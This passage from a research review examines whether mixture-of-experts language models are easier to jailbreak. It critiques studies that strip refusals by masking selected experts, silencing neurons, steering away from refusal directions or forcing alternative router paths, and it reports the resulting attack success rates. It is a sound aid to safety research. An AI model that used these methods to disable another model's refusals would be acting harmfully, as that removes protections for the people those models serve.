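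Active parameters cannot be the whole explanation either. In the Qwen1.5 pair, the dense model uses about twelve times as many parameters per token and has more than twice as many in total, yet its advantage was within the margin of error. The Mistral pair has the opposite imbalance, since Mixtral is larger than Mistral 7B on both counts and did no better. (*SAFEX* lists the dense model as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is also the name of a version without chat training. A refusal rate of 69.8% suggests that the researchers used the chat version.)

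Another possible cause is that Alibaba gave the two Qwen3 models different post-training, the stage that includes safety training. Qwen3-32B went through a four-stage process that included reinforcement learning, while Qwen3-30B-A3B learned mostly by distillation, in which a smaller model imitates the outputs of a larger one. Imitation could pass on refusals of plainly worded requests, which are easy to copy, but not the larger model's ability to recognise disguised ones. This would explain why the two models in the table refuse plain requests equally often but differ widely under jailbreaks. This explanation is conjecture, but the comparison cannot rule it out.

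A better test would compare Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-4B, which has a similar number of active parameters and similar post-training, including distillation. If the same jailbreaks reduce the dense model's refusals about as much, the router probably doesn't explain the gap in *SAFEX*. If the dense model keeps many more of its refusals, that would be stronger evidence that the mixture-of-experts architecture makes models easier to jailbreak.

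### Other comparisons

Comparisons across developers are less closely matched than the pairs in *SAFEX*, but they show how easily differences in attack success can be wrongly attributed to an architectural feature such as the router. In the second phase of its tests, *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* found attack success rates of 41.0% for Mixtral and 12.0% for DeepSeek-V3, both mixture-of-experts models. The dense Llama-3.1-70B had a rate of 17.4%, and the dense Qwen2.5-72B was level with DeepSeek-V3.

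The study discusses two other explanations for Mixtral's result. The first is that robustness depends on the number of active parameters. Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters per token, and its attack success rate falls between those of the 7-billion and 70-billion dense models. The second is that Mixtral was the oldest model in the test, and developers' safety training may have improved since its release. DeepSeek-V3 fits the first explanation less well, because it was as robust as Qwen2.5-72B while using about 37 billion parameters per token, roughly half as many.

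Factors other than architecture can also matter a lot. In the same study, Phi-3.5-mini, a small dense model with 3.8 billion parameters, had an attack success rate of 25.4%, less than half the 53.8% of Llama-3.2-3B and well below Mixtral's rate. The study suggests that better safety training may account for this. Phi-3.5-mini was also the only locally run model that used greedy decoding by default, which the study says may also have affected the result.

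A larger evaluation, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), tested 32 open models with 56 jailbreak techniques. Its results give no sign that mixture-of-experts models are generally easier to jailbreak. Two of the three safest families, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next, use mixtures of experts, while the three most vulnerable, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled, Mistral-v0.3 and Seed-OSS, are dense. The families differ in developer, age and training, so this ranking does not show that the architecture helps, although it does show that developers can overcome any disadvantage it has.

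### An earlier result from image recognition

Research on the robustness of mixtures of experts began before anyone tested chat models for jailbreaks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver et al., 2022) studied adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a mistake. Its analysis uses the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a model's constant is small, a slight change to the input cannot change the output much.

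They analysed a smooth mixture, in which every expert contributes:

f(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) · fᵢ(x)

Here pᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives to expert i. A small change in x affects the output by changing both the weights and what each expert computes. The bound that Puigcerver and colleagues proved has one term for each effect.

The experts' term is a weighted average of their Lipschitz constants, so it can't exceed the constant of the most sensitive expert. It can also be smaller than the constant of a comparable dense network. If the router sends similar inputs to the same expert, each expert has a simpler function to learn than the dense network does, and a simpler function may be less sensitive.

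The router's term is easiest to see with two experts and an input that is a single number. It is then the size of

p₁p₂ · (s₁ − s₂) · (f₁ − f₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the rates at which the router's two scores change with the input, and f₁ and f₂ are the experts' outputs. Suppose that s₁ − s₂ is 4 and f₁ − f₂ is 3. If the router is undecided, both weights are 0.5 and the term is 0.25 × 4 × 3 = 3. If it gives 99% of the weight to one expert, the term falls to 0.0099 × 4 × 3, or about 0.12. A mixture is therefore most exposed where the router is close to undecided between experts that compute very different things. If the experts agree, changes in routing hardly matter.

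In experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Puigcerver and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were more robust to adversarial attacks than dense image classifiers using the same amount of computation. The mixture-of-experts models were also robust to changes in the choice of experts, which suggests that the experts partly duplicated one another.

The choice of dense model may partly explain why this result conflicts with the Qwen3 result in *SAFEX*. A dense classifier that uses the same amount of computation as the mixture has far fewer total parameters, which gives the mixture an advantage. In the Qwen3 comparison, the two models have roughly the same number of total parameters, but the dense model has the advantage of using more computation.

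Robustness to small pixel changes also does not carry over directly to jailbreaks. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change when an attacker alters every pixel by an imperceptible amount. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because replacing even one token swaps one vector for another. Many jailbreaks go further and rewrite the whole request or surround it with new text. For a change that large, the bound would allow almost any output.

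Low sensitivity is also not always desirable in a chat model. An image classifier should give two nearly identical photographs of a dog the same label, but a chat model should explain how to kill a computer process and refuse to explain how to kill a neighbour. It has to react strongly to a small difference in wording. Jailbreaks often succeed by changing the wording of a request a lot while keeping its substance, and the Lipschitz constant does not measure whether a model recognises that the substance is the same.

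The mathematics differs too, because current language models select only the top k experts. In the worked example from the first section, expert 2 has a weight of 0.27. If a tiny change in the token's vector lifts expert 3's score just above expert 2's, the layer immediately replaces 0.27 · f₂(x) with 0.27 · f₃(x). No finite Lipschitz constant covers this jump unless the two experts produce the same output. The analysis is still useful for the narrower purpose of identifying when a change of route could matter, which is when experts have close scores and compute different things.

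### A test that would isolate the architecture

A controlled experiment would start by training a mixture-of-experts model and two dense models from scratch on the same text in the same order. If the mixture-of-experts model had 3 billion active parameters and 30 billion in total, one dense model would have 3 billion parameters and the other 30 billion. The researchers would then give all three the same safety training and attack them in the same way. Both dense models are necessary because a comparison with only one would face the same objections as the Qwen3 comparison.

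| Result for the mixture-of-experts model | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|
| Easier to jailbreak than both dense models | The architecture reduces robustness |
| Similar to the 3-billion model and easier to jailbreak than the 30-billion one | Robustness follows computation per token |
| Similar to the 30-billion model and harder to jailbreak than the 3-billion one | Robustness follows total parameters |
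| Harder to jailbreak than both dense models | The architecture increases robustness |

These interpretations assume that the larger dense model is more robust than the smaller one. If the mixture-of-experts model's robustness fell between theirs, the researchers would also need to compare it with a dense model of equal general ability. A more capable model may recognise more disguised harmful requests, but it may also understand more requests that a weaker model would fail to answer.

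To give the dense and mixture models the same safety training, the researchers should match the examples and the number of passes over them. They should tune the learning rate separately for each design, with equal effort, because a rate that suits a dense model may suit a mixture badly. They should also safety-train the mixture both with and without load balancing. If the weakness appeared in only one of these versions, it would come from a training choice that developers can change.

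Each design also needs several training runs. Random starting values affect which experts learn what, so one mixture may happen to concentrate refusal more than another. If the attack success rate varies between runs of the same design with a standard deviation of five points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between designs is about 11 points with three runs of each and just under five with ten. Sending more requests to a single pair of models cannot replace these runs, because it only measures those two models more precisely.

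The attack budget should also be equal, including the number of attempts per request, the length of the answers and the decoding settings. Some adaptive attacks use white-box access to calculate which changes to a prompt would make refusal less likely, but this calculation does not account for the sudden switches between experts in top-k routing. An attack developed on dense models might therefore do badly against a mixture even if the mixture is no safer. Including attacks designed for each architecture, as well as fixed prompts, would guard against this.

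Training a 30-billion-parameter model ten times is expensive, so researchers might start with much smaller models and check whether the result holds as size increases. A cheaper option is to take a dense model and a mixture that were released without safety training and give both the same safety training. This would remove the main objection to the Qwen3 comparison, although the models could still differ in their pretraining text. To reduce that difference, researchers could build the mixture from the dense model by copying its feed-forward networks to make the experts, then train both versions further on the same text before adding safety training. The copied experts start out identical, so unless they became different during this further training, the test would provide little evidence about models whose experts developed separately.

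## Does refusal depend on a small number of experts?

Some experts contribute more to refusal than others, but no study has found a small group of experts that a model needs in order to refuse. In the best-known result, *SAFEX* masked 12 of a model's 6,144 experts and removed nearly a quarter of its refusals. In one small model, masking 21 of 1,024 experts removed most refusals, but the same method left most refusals in place in four other models. The attacks with the highest average success rates were much broader, either silencing neurons in every layer that has experts or masking about a fifth of all experts on average. Methods for finding safety-critical experts also differ in which experts they identify.

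### Counting how busy each expert is

The usual way to look for safety-critical experts is to record which ones the router chooses when a model handles harmful requests. *SAFEX* runs a set of prompts X through the model and computes, for each expert e,

p(e | X) = Σᵢ Σₜ 1[e processes token t of prompt i] ÷ Σᵢ Tᵢ

The bracketed term is 1 if the expert processes the token and 0 otherwise, and Tᵢ is the number of tokens counted for prompt i. Suppose the set has two prompts of 40 and 60 tokens, and an expert processes 10 tokens of the first and 20 of the second. Its p is 30 ÷ 100, or 30%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token uses 8 of a layer's 128 experts, so the average p across a layer's experts is 6.25%, and 30% would be unusually high.

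A ranking from one set of prompts may reflect whatever happened to be in that set. *SAFEX* therefore draws several samples from a larger collection, ranks the experts in each, and keeps only those that rank high every time. Suppose there are three samples, and the three busiest experts in each are as follows:

| Sample | Busiest experts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, D |
| 3 | A, E, B |

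Only A and B appear in all three lists, so C, D and E are eliminated. If the samples are independent and an expert has a 50% chance of appearing in each list by luck, its chance of appearing in all three is one in eight.

This step guards against chance results but not against a bias that all the samples share. An expert that mostly handles punctuation would be active in every sample, so it would pass.

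### Detecting harm and controlling the reply

*SAFEX* applies this procedure to plain harmful requests, to jailbreak versions of the same requests, and to harmless prompts. It then defines two groups:

detection experts = busy on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks

control experts = busy on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreaks

A disguised request is still harmful, so experts that detect harm should stay active, while experts that help produce a refusal should become less active when the disguise works. If experts A and B pass the test for plain requests, and A and F pass it for jailbreaks, then A is a detection expert and B is a control expert.

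Neither definition uses harmless prompts. An expert that handles punctuation would be active on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, so it would count as a detection expert.

The control group has other problems. A jailbreak changes the length and style of a request, so an expert might drop off the list because it is most active on short questions. The models still refused about half of the jailbreaks, so the comparison does not cleanly separate refusals from harmful answers. Because the count includes reply tokens, an expert could also qualify by helping to generate an apology after the refusal is effectively determined.

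To check the detection experts, the researchers used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only an expert's output. The probe takes the average of that output over the prompt's tokens, a vector h, and estimates the probability of harm as

σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are learned from labelled prompts, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a probe on each detection expert and, for comparison, on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. The detection experts' probes were consistently more accurate on held-out prompts.

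The probes show that these experts' outputs contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it to refuse. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in vocabulary, so a probe can succeed by detecting words such as "steal". An expert that is selected often also processes more of each prompt, which could by itself make its average output more informative. Comparing these experts with others selected equally often would have been fairer than comparing them with random ones.

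### Masking 12 of 6,144 experts

The researchers tested the control experts more directly, by excluding them from the router's choice so that other experts took their place, and measuring how often the model refused plain harmful requests.

| Model | Routed experts | Masked | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 22.0 |
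| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1,440 | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 1,728 | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 20.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 19.6 |

These are large effects for so few experts, but about three quarters of the refusals remained in each model. The experts also do more of the computation than their number suggests. An average Mixtral expert processes a quarter of the tokens that pass through its layer, and the researchers chose experts that processed more than most.

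*SAFEX* does not report masking random experts for comparison. Its closest test ran the selection procedure without the stability step, which selected 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Masking those 15 lowered the refusal rate by only 7.0 points, to 86.6%. The effect of masking the 12 experts chosen by the full procedure therefore seems to depend on more than how many were masked, although the two sets may also have differed in how many tokens they processed.

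The masking test measured only refusals, not how many of the new answers were harmful. A later study reproduced the method and measured this.

### Silencing neurons instead of whole experts

Wu and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) identified experts that were heavily used on harmful prompts, then silenced the neurons within them that were much more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Across eight models, this raised the average attack success rate from 7.4% to 64.9%. The silenced neurons made up an average of 2.6% of the neurons in the targeted layers, and no more than 2.9% in any model.

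The table compares attack success rates for this, their reproduction of *SAFEX*, and a control in which they silenced random neurons in the same experts.

| Model | Unmodified | Random neurons | Reproduction of *SAFEX* | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 6.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (July 2025 version) | 0.3% | 0.6% | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.6% | 0.6% | 26.8% | 56.5% |
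| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.5% | 16.3% | 48.8% | 64.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5.1% | 7.3% | 35.0% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 22.0% | 18.5% | 35.6% | 53.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 10.9% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 76.9% |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 6.1% | 21.1% | 30.0% | 73.1% |
| Average | 7.4% | 11.8% | 29.9% | 64.9% |

Silencing random neurons had little effect on most models, so random damage cannot explain the result for the selected neurons. It more plausibly explains part of the *SAFEX* column, since silencing random neurons on Hunyuan-A13B raised the rate exactly as much as masking the experts did.

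The gap between 29.9% and 64.9% does not show that neurons matter more than experts, because the neuron method also covered far more of the model. It covered every layer that has experts and, in each one, three times as many routed experts as one token uses (six of eight for Mixtral). The average rate was 37.0% when Wu and colleagues limited the method to as many experts as one token uses, and 40.8% when they limited it to the first half of the layers.

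The effect also grew gradually with the strength of the intervention. Reducing the selected neurons' activity by 35% gave an average attack success rate of 22.4%, and reducing it by 65% gave 45.0%. This gradual rise fits better with many contributions that add up than with a few experts working like a switch, which would more likely produce a sudden jump.

Four of the eight models have shared experts. Silencing only the selected neurons in the shared experts of these four models gave an average attack success rate of 36.6%, about the same as the 38.8% from silencing only those in routed experts. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the shared experts had a larger effect, with a success rate of 42.2% compared with 13.1% for the routed experts. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, silencing the neurons in shared experts gave a rate of 14.1%, which is lower than the unmodified model's, while silencing those in routed experts gave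 48.6%.

Refusal in Qwen1.5-MoE therefore depends heavily on a small number of experts, but these are the shared experts, which process every token. A search that only counts the router's choices cannot find them. This dependence is closer to a dense model's, since changing the routing cannot bypass a shared expert.

Masking whole experts can have an equally large effect. *Large Language Lobotomy* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, February 2026) reported that it raised the average attack success rate on the same eight models from 7.3% to 70.4%. However, the number of experts masked was not small. At the highest attack success rates, it averaged 19.5% of all routed experts, ranging from 8.7% in Pangu-Pro-MoE to 47.7% in Mixtral. The 70.4% figure also allows the number of masked experts to vary between requests. When the researchers masked a fixed share of experts for all requests, the average attack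 success rate did not exceed 27.5% at any of the three levels they tried.

### Busy on harmless prompts too

If certain experts specialise in safety, they should be used more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Wu and colleagues checked this in a middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B and of DeepSeek-MoE-16B. The experts used often on harmful prompts were also used often on harmless ones, with only slight differences. The researchers point out that load balancing discourages specialisation, and that a harmful question may differ from a harmless one by a single word, as when "cake" becomes "bomb". They conclude that a dedicated safety expert "may not exist" and that refusal comes from many frequently used experts working together.

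*Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) supports the observation with later results from five models. In each model, the ten experts used most often for harmful prompts and the ten used most often for harmless prompts had between four and seven experts in common. The paper also compared the whole pattern of expert use for the two kinds of prompt, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), and found values from 0.007 to 0.041.

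Wu and colleagues still think that the busiest experts matter most for refusal. They removed experts one at a time from the same two models, starting with the busiest on harmful prompts in one run and the least busy in another. Removing the busiest experts quickly raised the attack success rate, while removing the least busy ones had little effect or lowered it. But busy experts also do more of the work unrelated to safety. They stopped at 14 experts per layer because the models then began to write nonsense, especially when losing their busiest experts. The experiment therefore cannot separate an expert's role in refusal from its share of the general workload.

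When Wu and colleagues extended the test to all eight models, the results were irregular. Masking the busiest expert in each layer of Mixtral gave an attack success rate of 56.9%, but masking the two busiest gave 21.7%. In Qwen1.5-MoE, masking the eight busiest routed experts per layer gave only 15.7%, which fits the large role of its shared experts. They interpret the steep rises in some models as evidence that refusal is localised in specific, heavily used experts, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier conclusion that refusal is distributed.

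### Use and influence

How often an expert is active is a poor measure of how much it matters for refusal. An expert that processes only the last token of a 50-token request has an activity of 2%, but if its output changes the first word of the reply from "Sorry" to "Sure", it matters more than an expert that processes half of the request. This case is realistic, because in the tests with fewer experts per token, most answers that turned harmful differed from the original at the first token.

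Siddiky and colleagues compared frequency with a measure of influence called the router gradient, the rate at which the model's error in predicting the text changes when the router's weights for an expert change slightly. If raising one weight by 0.01 raises the error by 0.002, the gradient for that weight is 0.2. They averaged the size of the gradient over all the router's weights for each expert.

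For both measures, they ranked the experts by each expert's average over 500 harmful prompts minus its average over 500 harmless ones. They then masked the top-ranked experts and labelled the model's replies to 100 other harmful requests by hand. They repeated this for five models and five set sizes, giving 25 comparisons.

With equal numbers of experts, the gradient sets reduced refusals more than the frequency sets in 24 of the 25 comparisons, and more than the average of ten random sets in all 25. The results were the same when the researchers matched the sets by the share of tokens they processed instead of by the number of experts. In a third test, the frequency sets contained the same number of experts in each layer as the gradient sets. The gradient sets reduced refusals more in 23 comparisons and equally in two.

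The table gives results from this third test, at the smallest set size that produced each model's largest gradient effect.

| Model | Experts masked | Refusals before (of 100) | After masking by gradient | After masking by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 21 | 34 | 9 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 35 | 82 | 59 | 78 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 | 94 | 74 | 93 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 31 | 94 | 82 | 93 |
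| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 58 | 49 | 54 |

OLMoE, a small model with fully open training data, shows the clearest difference between the two ways of choosing which experts to mask. Masking experts chosen by gradient removed 25 of its 34 refusals, while masking the same number of frequently used experts in the same layers made it refuse more often. In the other models, even the better method left most refusals in place. The changes in Mixtral are small enough that much of them could be due to chance.

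The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B seem to conflict with those of *SAFEX*, which lowered refusals by 22 points with 12 experts chosen by frequency. Siddiky and colleagues masked the ten highest-ranked experts by frequency and lost only four of 94 refusals. However, the two studies measure frequency differently. *SAFEX* includes tokens from the reply and compares plain requests with jailbreaks, whereas Siddiky and colleagues count only prompt tokens and compare harmful requests with harmless ones. *SAFEX* could therefore select experts that are active while the model writes a refusal and that a prompt-only count misses. The newer study shows that frequency on the prompt is a poor guide to which experts refusal depends on, but it does not test the *SAFEX* selection.

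The gradient is computed from the model's error in predicting the words of the prompt, not from its decision to refuse, so it is unclear why it should find experts that matter for refusal. The selected experts tended to be in later layers, but the test with matched layers shows that layer position is not the whole explanation.

An earlier study of a single model also found that how often experts are used differs from how much influence they have. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared ten harmful prompts with ten harmless ones. For the harmful prompts, it took 174 of Mixtral's 256 experts to account for 80% of the routing, but only 92 to account for 80% of the gradient. The router was most selective in layers 8 to 15 of 32, while the gradient was largest in the final layer. Across the two kinds of prompt, 216 experts had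 similar routing frequencies and 245 had similar gradients, though these counts depend on thresholds that Siddiky chose by inspecting the data.

Siddiky then masked two sets of five experts that had scored higher on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. Refusals of 100 harmful requests still fell, from 24 to 14 with the frequency set and from 34 to 22 with the gradient set. This is some evidence against the idea that refusal depends on experts that respond to harm.

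However, the evidence is weak. The unmodified model refused 24 requests in one run and 34 in the other, a difference as large as the first effect, and the study has no random control. Comparing answers request by request gives slightly stronger evidence. With the frequency set, 18 requests went from refused to answered and eight went the other way. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 13 trials. With the gradient set, the split was 15 to three, which chance would produce less than once in 100 trials.

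### Different methods find different experts

Even a single score can select different experts, depending on how researchers combine it across prompts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) ranked OLMoE's experts separately for each batch of jailbreak prompts, and 86% to 96% of the selected experts were in the first four of its 16 layers. When the paper averaged the same score over all batches, the result was about equally high in every layer. The paper's explanation is that early experts react strongly but in opposite directions to different jailbreaks, so their reactions cancel out in the average, while later experts react weakly but consistently. A claim that safety is located in early or late layers may therefore depend as much on how the scores were averaged as on the model.

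Choosing experts by routing frequency also works better in some tests than the router-gradient results suggest. *RASET* (2026), which fine-tunes selected experts instead of masking them, compared several ways of selecting them. Contrasting the routing of harmful and harmless prompts worked better than measuring how much removing each expert weakened refusal. The paper suggests that the second method may pick experts that supply stock refusal phrases or general fluency. If so, the best experts to fine-tune need not be the ones whose removal weakens refusal most, and "safety-critical" means different things in fine-tuning and masking studies.

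A third approach leaves all the experts in place. Earlier work on dense models found that activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ, on average, along a consistent direction, and that subtracting this direction suppresses refusal. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE. Subtracting a direction taken from a whole layer's output produced attack success rates of 65% to 95%.

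They then took directions from the outputs of individual experts. When they could choose the layer and token position freely, a direction from one expert recovered 78% of the full effect on average. When they had to use the location that worked best for the whole layer, it recovered 54%. If the full method succeeded on 80 of 100 requests, these figures would correspond to success on about 62 and 43 requests.

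The 78% does not prove that one expert controls refusal, because all the experts in a layer receive the same vector, which already contains what attention and earlier layers have computed about the request. Several experts could pass on much the same signal, and the model might refuse just as often if any one of them were removed. Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is unevenly distributed and that no single mechanism governs it. They also found that the experts singled out by routing statistics did not reliably indicate which directions would work.

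### Controls and general ability

The table lists the controls in the five studies that masked experts or neurons.

| Study | Random control | Control for how busy the experts are | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFEX* | None for masking | None | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues | Random neurons | Random neurons in the same experts | Five tests |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Equal number of random experts | None | Five tests |
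| Siddiky and colleagues | Ten random sets per model | Equal share of tokens | Checked only for broken answers and new refusals |
| Siddiky | None | None | Not reported |

When te Lintelo and colleagues masked random experts, the average attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 16.9%, and in Mixtral it reached 34.7%. Masking the same number of experts selected by their safety score raised the average to 70.4%. Some of that gap may reflect workload, because the score is summed over all the tokens an expert processes, so experts that process more tokens have more chances to score highly.

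Wu and colleagues controlled for workload differently, by silencing random neurons in the same experts. This comparison shows that the selected neurons differ from their neighbours. To show that the experts themselves are special, researchers would have to select neurons by the same method in other experts and find a smaller effect.

Wu and colleagues report average losses in general ability of 2.4 to 6.6 percentage points across their five tests and describe the damage as limited. Some models lost much more. DeepSeek-MoE-16B's score on the grammar test fell from 75.1% to 51.3%, and Phi-3.5-MoE's on a set of school science questions fell from 63.9% to 43.1%.

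Some of their scores for the unmodified models are also implausibly low. They report 13.0% for Phi-3.5-MoE on WinoGrande, where each question has two options and guessing would score about 50%. te Lintelo and colleagues measured 76.2% for the same model. On the science questions, they report 27.1% for Pangu-Pro-MoE, while te Lintelo and colleagues report 94.0%. Scores this low suggest that the models' answers often failed to match the expected format. If so, a real loss of ability could go undetected.

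The figures from te Lintelo and colleagues are therefore more informative. The researchers masked enough experts in each model to reach its highest attack success rate. This lowered the models' average score over five tests by 3.5 points. Mixtral's average fell by 8.8 points, while Pangu-Pro-MoE's rose by 4.3.

Phi-3.5-MoE was the exception to the high success rates. Its output became incoherent before the success rate could exceed 29.4%, which te Lintelo and colleagues attribute to experts that serve both refusal and general language. Wu and colleagues reached 56.5% on this model by silencing only selected neurons within experts. Refusal and fluency in Phi-3.5-MoE thus seem to share experts but depend on partly different neurons inside them.

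## Does the router decide whether a model refuses?

Most of the evidence suggests that the router doesn't normally decide whether a model refuses, although someone who can alter a running model can often stop it refusing by changing which experts its routers choose. In the models that researchers have examined, routing depends more on a request's topic than on whether the model refuses it.

One possibility is that harmful requests normally pass through experts that learned to refuse, and the model complies when a request bypasses them. Another is that the router sends tokens to experts suited to the topic, and the refusal comes from what those experts compute, or from attention. Comparing a refused request with an answered one on the same topic can help distinguish these accounts, because their routes should differ clearly under the first but be much the same under the second, with the difference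 in the vectors passed along the route.

### Changing the router's choice in five layers

The main evidence for the first account is *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. It introduces a score for how important each layer's router is to safety. The researchers give the model a harmful request, replace the router's choice in one layer with a random set of the same number of experts, and record the probability that the reply opens with an agreeing word such as "sure" or "yes". They do this with 20 random sets. The router's score is the largest rise in the logarithm of that probability:

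score = max over random sets of [ln p(agreeing word, random set) − ln p(agreeing word, normal route)]

Suppose the probability is 0.1% on the normal route and the most effective random set raises it to 5%. That is a 50-fold increase, so the score is ln 50, or 3.9. The highest average for any layer was 8.60, in Mixtral, which corresponds to about a 5,400-fold increase. High scores were concentrated in a few layers, which varied by model. They were early layers in Mixtral, for example, and the first, middle and last layers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

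The score measures how far an imposed route can move the output, not what the router normally does. It can also be very high for a model that would still refuse. For example, a 5,400-fold increase could raise the probability of an agreeing first word from about 0.002% to 10%, and the model would still be more likely to open with something else.

Jiang and colleagues therefore tested whether models actually gave harmful answers. They changed the choice of experts in the five layers with the highest scores, using the same replacements for every request. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, this raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 15% to 79%. The table gives the results for all four models.

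| Model | JailbreakBench, normal routing | JailbreakBench, five layers changed | AdvBench, normal routing | AdvBench, five layers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15% | 79% | 2% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40% | 68% | 6% | 80% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7% | 37% | 0% | 74% |
| OLMoE | 0% | 34% | 0% | 14% |

The DeepSeek result does not depend on which requests the researchers used to choose the replacements. Replacements chosen on AdvBench gave 69% on JailbreakBench, and those chosen on JailbreakBench gave 86% on AdvBench.

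General damage to the model explains only part of the effect. Changing five layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced its accuracy on school-level maths problems from 56% to 34%. When only two layers were changed, accuracy stayed at 56%, but the attack success rate on JailbreakBench still reached 53%.

As a control, the researchers put random experts into randomly chosen layers of the same model. This gave attack success rates of 21% to 24% on JailbreakBench, so arbitrary changes to the route have little effect on refusal. However, the main test used different layers, and the researchers had selected replacement experts that made words of agreement more likely. To show that those five routers matter more than others, they would have to select replacements in the same way in five low-scoring layers and find a smaller effect.

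When Jiang and colleagues searched for a separate route for each request, the average attack success rate across the four models reached 90% on JailbreakBench and 98% on AdvBench. Each router in DeepSeek-V2-Lite can choose six of 64 experts in almost 75 million ways, so a route that leads to compliance can exist without the router ever choosing it.

Jiang and colleagues say such routes exist because refusal depends heavily on certain layers and because some experts learned little from safety training, the hypothesis from the first section. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments did not measure how much safety training any expert had received.

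### Refusing and complying on the same topic

*RASET* compares routes that models take without interference, which is a more direct test of what routers normally respond to. It uses two measures of similarity. For the first, the researchers list the eight experts in each layer that receive the most routing weight over a text, then count how many appear on the lists for both texts. A score of 8 means that the lists match. The second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares all the routing weights:

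JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ ÷ Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ ÷ Mᵢ)

Here P and Q are the two sets of weights and M is their average. The divergence is 0 if the two sets are identical. It is about 0.11 if two experts have weights of 0.73 and 0.27 for one token, and 0.27 and 0.73 for another.

The first of *RASET*'s three comparisons holds the harmful request fixed and varies the reply. The researchers gave the model a refusal and a compliant answer to process, and recorded how it routed the tokens of each reply. As a control, they compared refusals of different harmful requests.

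| Model | Shared experts (of 8), refusal and compliance | Shared experts (of 8), two refusals | Divergence, refusal and compliance | Divergence, two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.92 | 5.34 | 0.043 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.014 | 0.349 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

In all three models, a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request had more similar routes than the control pairs, which were refusals of two different requests. Refusals often share stock phrases, which should have made the control pairs' routes more alike, so this is good evidence that writing a refusal does not require its own set of experts. The size of the difference is less certain. For Qwen3-30B, routing divergence was 26 times as high for the control pairs, but they shared only half an expert fewer.

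This comparison cannot show what makes the model refuse. A language model processes text from left to right, so the request's tokens take the same route in both runs, which differ only after the point where the model would choose the first word of its reply. That word often determines whether the reply is a refusal.

The second comparison uses harmless coding and translation requests. The researchers added text that leads the model to refuse and checked how much the routing of the prompt changed. The versions with and without this text shared 7.04 of 8 experts for coding and 7.68 for translation, with divergences of 0.0098 and 0.0346. When both prompts contained the added text but one asked for code and the other for a translation, they shared only 2.93 experts and the divergence was 0.3379. (A follow-up by the same group, *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), gives the two small divergences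 in the opposite order. Either way, they are about a tenth of the difference between topics, or less.)

Refusing because of an instruction in the prompt may work differently from refusing because of safety training. Coding and translation also differ in much more than topic, since one involves computer code and the other ordinary sentences. Two topics discussed in plain English would probably have more similar routes.

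For the third comparison, the researchers rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure. For example, a request for plans to turn a city into ruins became a request for plans to build a beautiful city. The average divergence within these pairs was 0.1006, compared with 0.2362 between random harmful requests and 0.2282 between random harmless ones. *RASET* emphasises that the first figure is much lower than the other two, but it is still over 40% of either. Routing therefore changed noticeably when the intent of a request changed.

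It is hard to tell how much of that change was due to the intent. Some rewrites also changed the topic, which would raise the divergence. For example, a request about interfering in someone's marriage became one about courtship. But matched requests share many words in similar positions, which lowers the divergence whatever the topic. The researchers would need a further control that changes as many words without making a request more or less harmful. *RASET* also lists only seven pairs, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

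All three comparisons average over many tokens and layers, so they could miss a small difference that matters. In the first section's example, a 50-token question involved 2,000 routing decisions. If refusal depended on five routers' choices for the last token, those choices would be 0.25% of the total and would barely affect the average.

### Training the experts while the router stays fixed

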